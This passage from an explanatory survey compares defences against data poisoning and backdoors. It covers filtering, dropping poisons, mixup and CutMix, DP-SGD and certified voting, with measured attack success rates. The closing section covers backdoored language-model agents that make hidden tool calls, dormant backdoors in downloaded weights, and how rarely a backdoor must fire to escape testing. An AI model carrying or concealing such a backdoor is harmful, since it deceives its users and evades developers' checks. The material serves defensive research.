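The "fixed" columns give the share of successful attacks that the defence undid. For malware, the RONI figures cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI finished in time. Target-aware RONI fixed 40% of the attacks on the exploit predictor but cut its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by a third. Micromodels fixed none of these attacks and cut the score by two thirds. For data breaches, micromodels fixed more than half the attacks and lowered the score by 9%.

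Limiting what the attacker could change helped more. Attacks on the exploit predictor had a 6% success rate, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to its use of some features from public vulnerability databases that the attacker couldn't edit. Against the breach predictor, the success rate was 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker controlled fewer features. This protection isn't available for photographs, because whoever supplies a picture controls all its pixels.

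### Dropping or training on poisons

A developer can also remove poisons during training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) proposes EPIC, which repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from those of the rest of their class. Effective poisons should be among the dropped examples, because they have to move the weights in a different direction from clean examples of the same class.

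The test used a frozen feature extractor that the attacker also had, a perturbation bound of 8, and 50,000 images, 1% of them poisoned. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 86 of 100 trials without the defence and in 1% of trials with it, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. This is the strongest result for any defence against a white-box attack on a frozen extractor, but the test didn't include poisons designed so that their gradients resemble those of clean images.

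*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) instead adapts adversarial training to poisoning. The developer attacks their own network during training, then trains it on the resulting poisons and their targets, all correctly labelled. Against Bullseye Polytope with only the last layer retrained, this was as effective as the filters and reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training. The protection remained when a user retrained the network's last layer on poisoned data without any defence, so an organisation that releases pretrained models could protect users who take no precautions.

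### Mixing pictures together

Strong augmentation is simpler to apply. Mixup replaces training pictures with weighted averages of several pictures and averages their labels in the same way:

x̂ = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, ŷ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ, where the weights λᵢ add up to 1.

Blending a poisoned picture labelled "dog" with another picture at equal weights reduces a change of 8 in a pixel's value to 4 and makes the label half "dog" and half the other picture's label. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and weights the labels by area.

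In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia and colleagues tested both on attacks designed for transfer learning, with 20 trials each.

| Attack | No defence | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |

They attribute the difference between the first two attacks to how the attacker makes the poisons. Feature collision crafts each poison separately, and augmentation easily disturbs it, whereas Convex Polytope's poisons surround the target as a group. The augmentations did not reduce accuracy in a separate test with a simple patch backdoor in a tenth of one class. The undefended network scored 94.3%, compared with 94.4% with mixup and 95.1% with CutMix.

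### Limiting each example's pull

Gradient clipping with noise, known as DP-SGD, restricts how much any example can change the weights. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the training step follows

(1/B) [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where C is the largest length allowed for one gradient. In the dog-and-fish classifier, where one poison could pull as hard as 99 clean pictures, setting C to 0.1 would reduce its pull to that of ten. The noise then obscures part of what remains, but it also obscures what the network should learn from clean pictures.

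The clearest measurements of this cost, and of how well defences work when the attacker knows about them, come from networks trained from scratch. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports gradient-matching attacks on a ResNet-18, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16. The attacker who knew about the defence crafted the poisons with that defence in place.

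| Defence | Success, attacker unaware | Success, attacker informed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond crops and flips | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, little noise (0.01) | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, more noise (0.05) | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup of two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout (a black patch hides part of the picture) | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
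| MaxUp with cutout (trains on the worst of four versions) | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Only MaxUp kept an informed attacker's success rate near 20%, and it lowered accuracy by 6 points. Enough noise to almost eliminate the basic attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and 40% of informed attacks still succeeded. The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off holds for two-picture mixup, CutMix and cutout, but at least 60% of informed attacks succeeded against these defences.

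The apparent advantage for attackers unaware of CutMix is probably due to chance. Borgnia and colleagues describe 20 runs per setting, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Some of the percentages aren't possible with exactly 20 runs, so the number of runs may have varied.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a prediction, however the attacker makes them. Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence divides the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content alone, so one added example can affect only one classifier.

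Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 150 for "fish", 90 for "dog" and 10 for "cat". Each poisoned picture added to the training data can switch at most one vote from "fish" to "dog", which narrows the 60-vote lead by two. After 29 such pictures, "fish" still leads by at least 121 votes to 119, but 30 could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore guaranteed against any 29 added pictures, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. If the attacker alters existing pictures instead, the guarantee covers only 14, because altering a picture may move it from one part of the training data to another and so change two votes.

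The certificate guarantees only that the vote stays the same, so the vote may still be wrong. Each classifier must also learn from a small training set. With 50,000 pictures split among 250 classifiers, each trains on only 200, and even a unanimous vote is certain to survive no more than 124 added poisons, far fewer than the 500 that attackers may add in many experiments. A good pretrained extractor should help, because a final layer can learn from few examples. But if all the classifiers share that extractor, the proof covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor in the extractor could change every vote at once.

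Differential privacy, the theory behind DP-SGD, guarantees in its simplest form that adding one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. Adding n examples multiplies it by at most e^(nε). If a clean model would mislabel the target with a probability of 1% and ε = 1, the limit with five poisons is about 148 times higher, which exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. *DP-InstaHide* proves that adding noise to mixtures of k pictures makes ε at least k times smaller than adding the noise alone. Mixing four pictures would therefore reduce ε to 0.25 or less, and the same five poisons could raise the probability to no more than 3.5%.

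### Language models and downloaded weights

The nearest-neighbour filter needs class labels, which pretraining text doesn't have. A check on overall performance would have missed Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents.

At the pass rate Graf and colleagues estimated in 2026, ordinary cleaning of web text forces an attacker to post about 18 times as many comments as they would without filtering. Comments written to resemble high-quality text might pass more often.

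Further clean training works best when it targets the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples with this approach than with general fine-tuning. Like target-aware RONI, targeted training depends on the developer knowing what to look for.

Developers should test for backdoors in both the downloaded weights and the adapted model, because the latent backdoor and BadBone stay inactive until the model is adapted.

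Some backdoors can be detected because they sometimes activate without the trigger. If a model makes a hidden tool call on 2% of ordinary prompts, testing 150 independent prompts gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 prompts. Recording every tool call during testing could therefore expose a badly hidden backdoor, like some of those in *SilentCall*. It would not have exposed the one planted by Hu and colleagues, whose command never appeared without its trigger.
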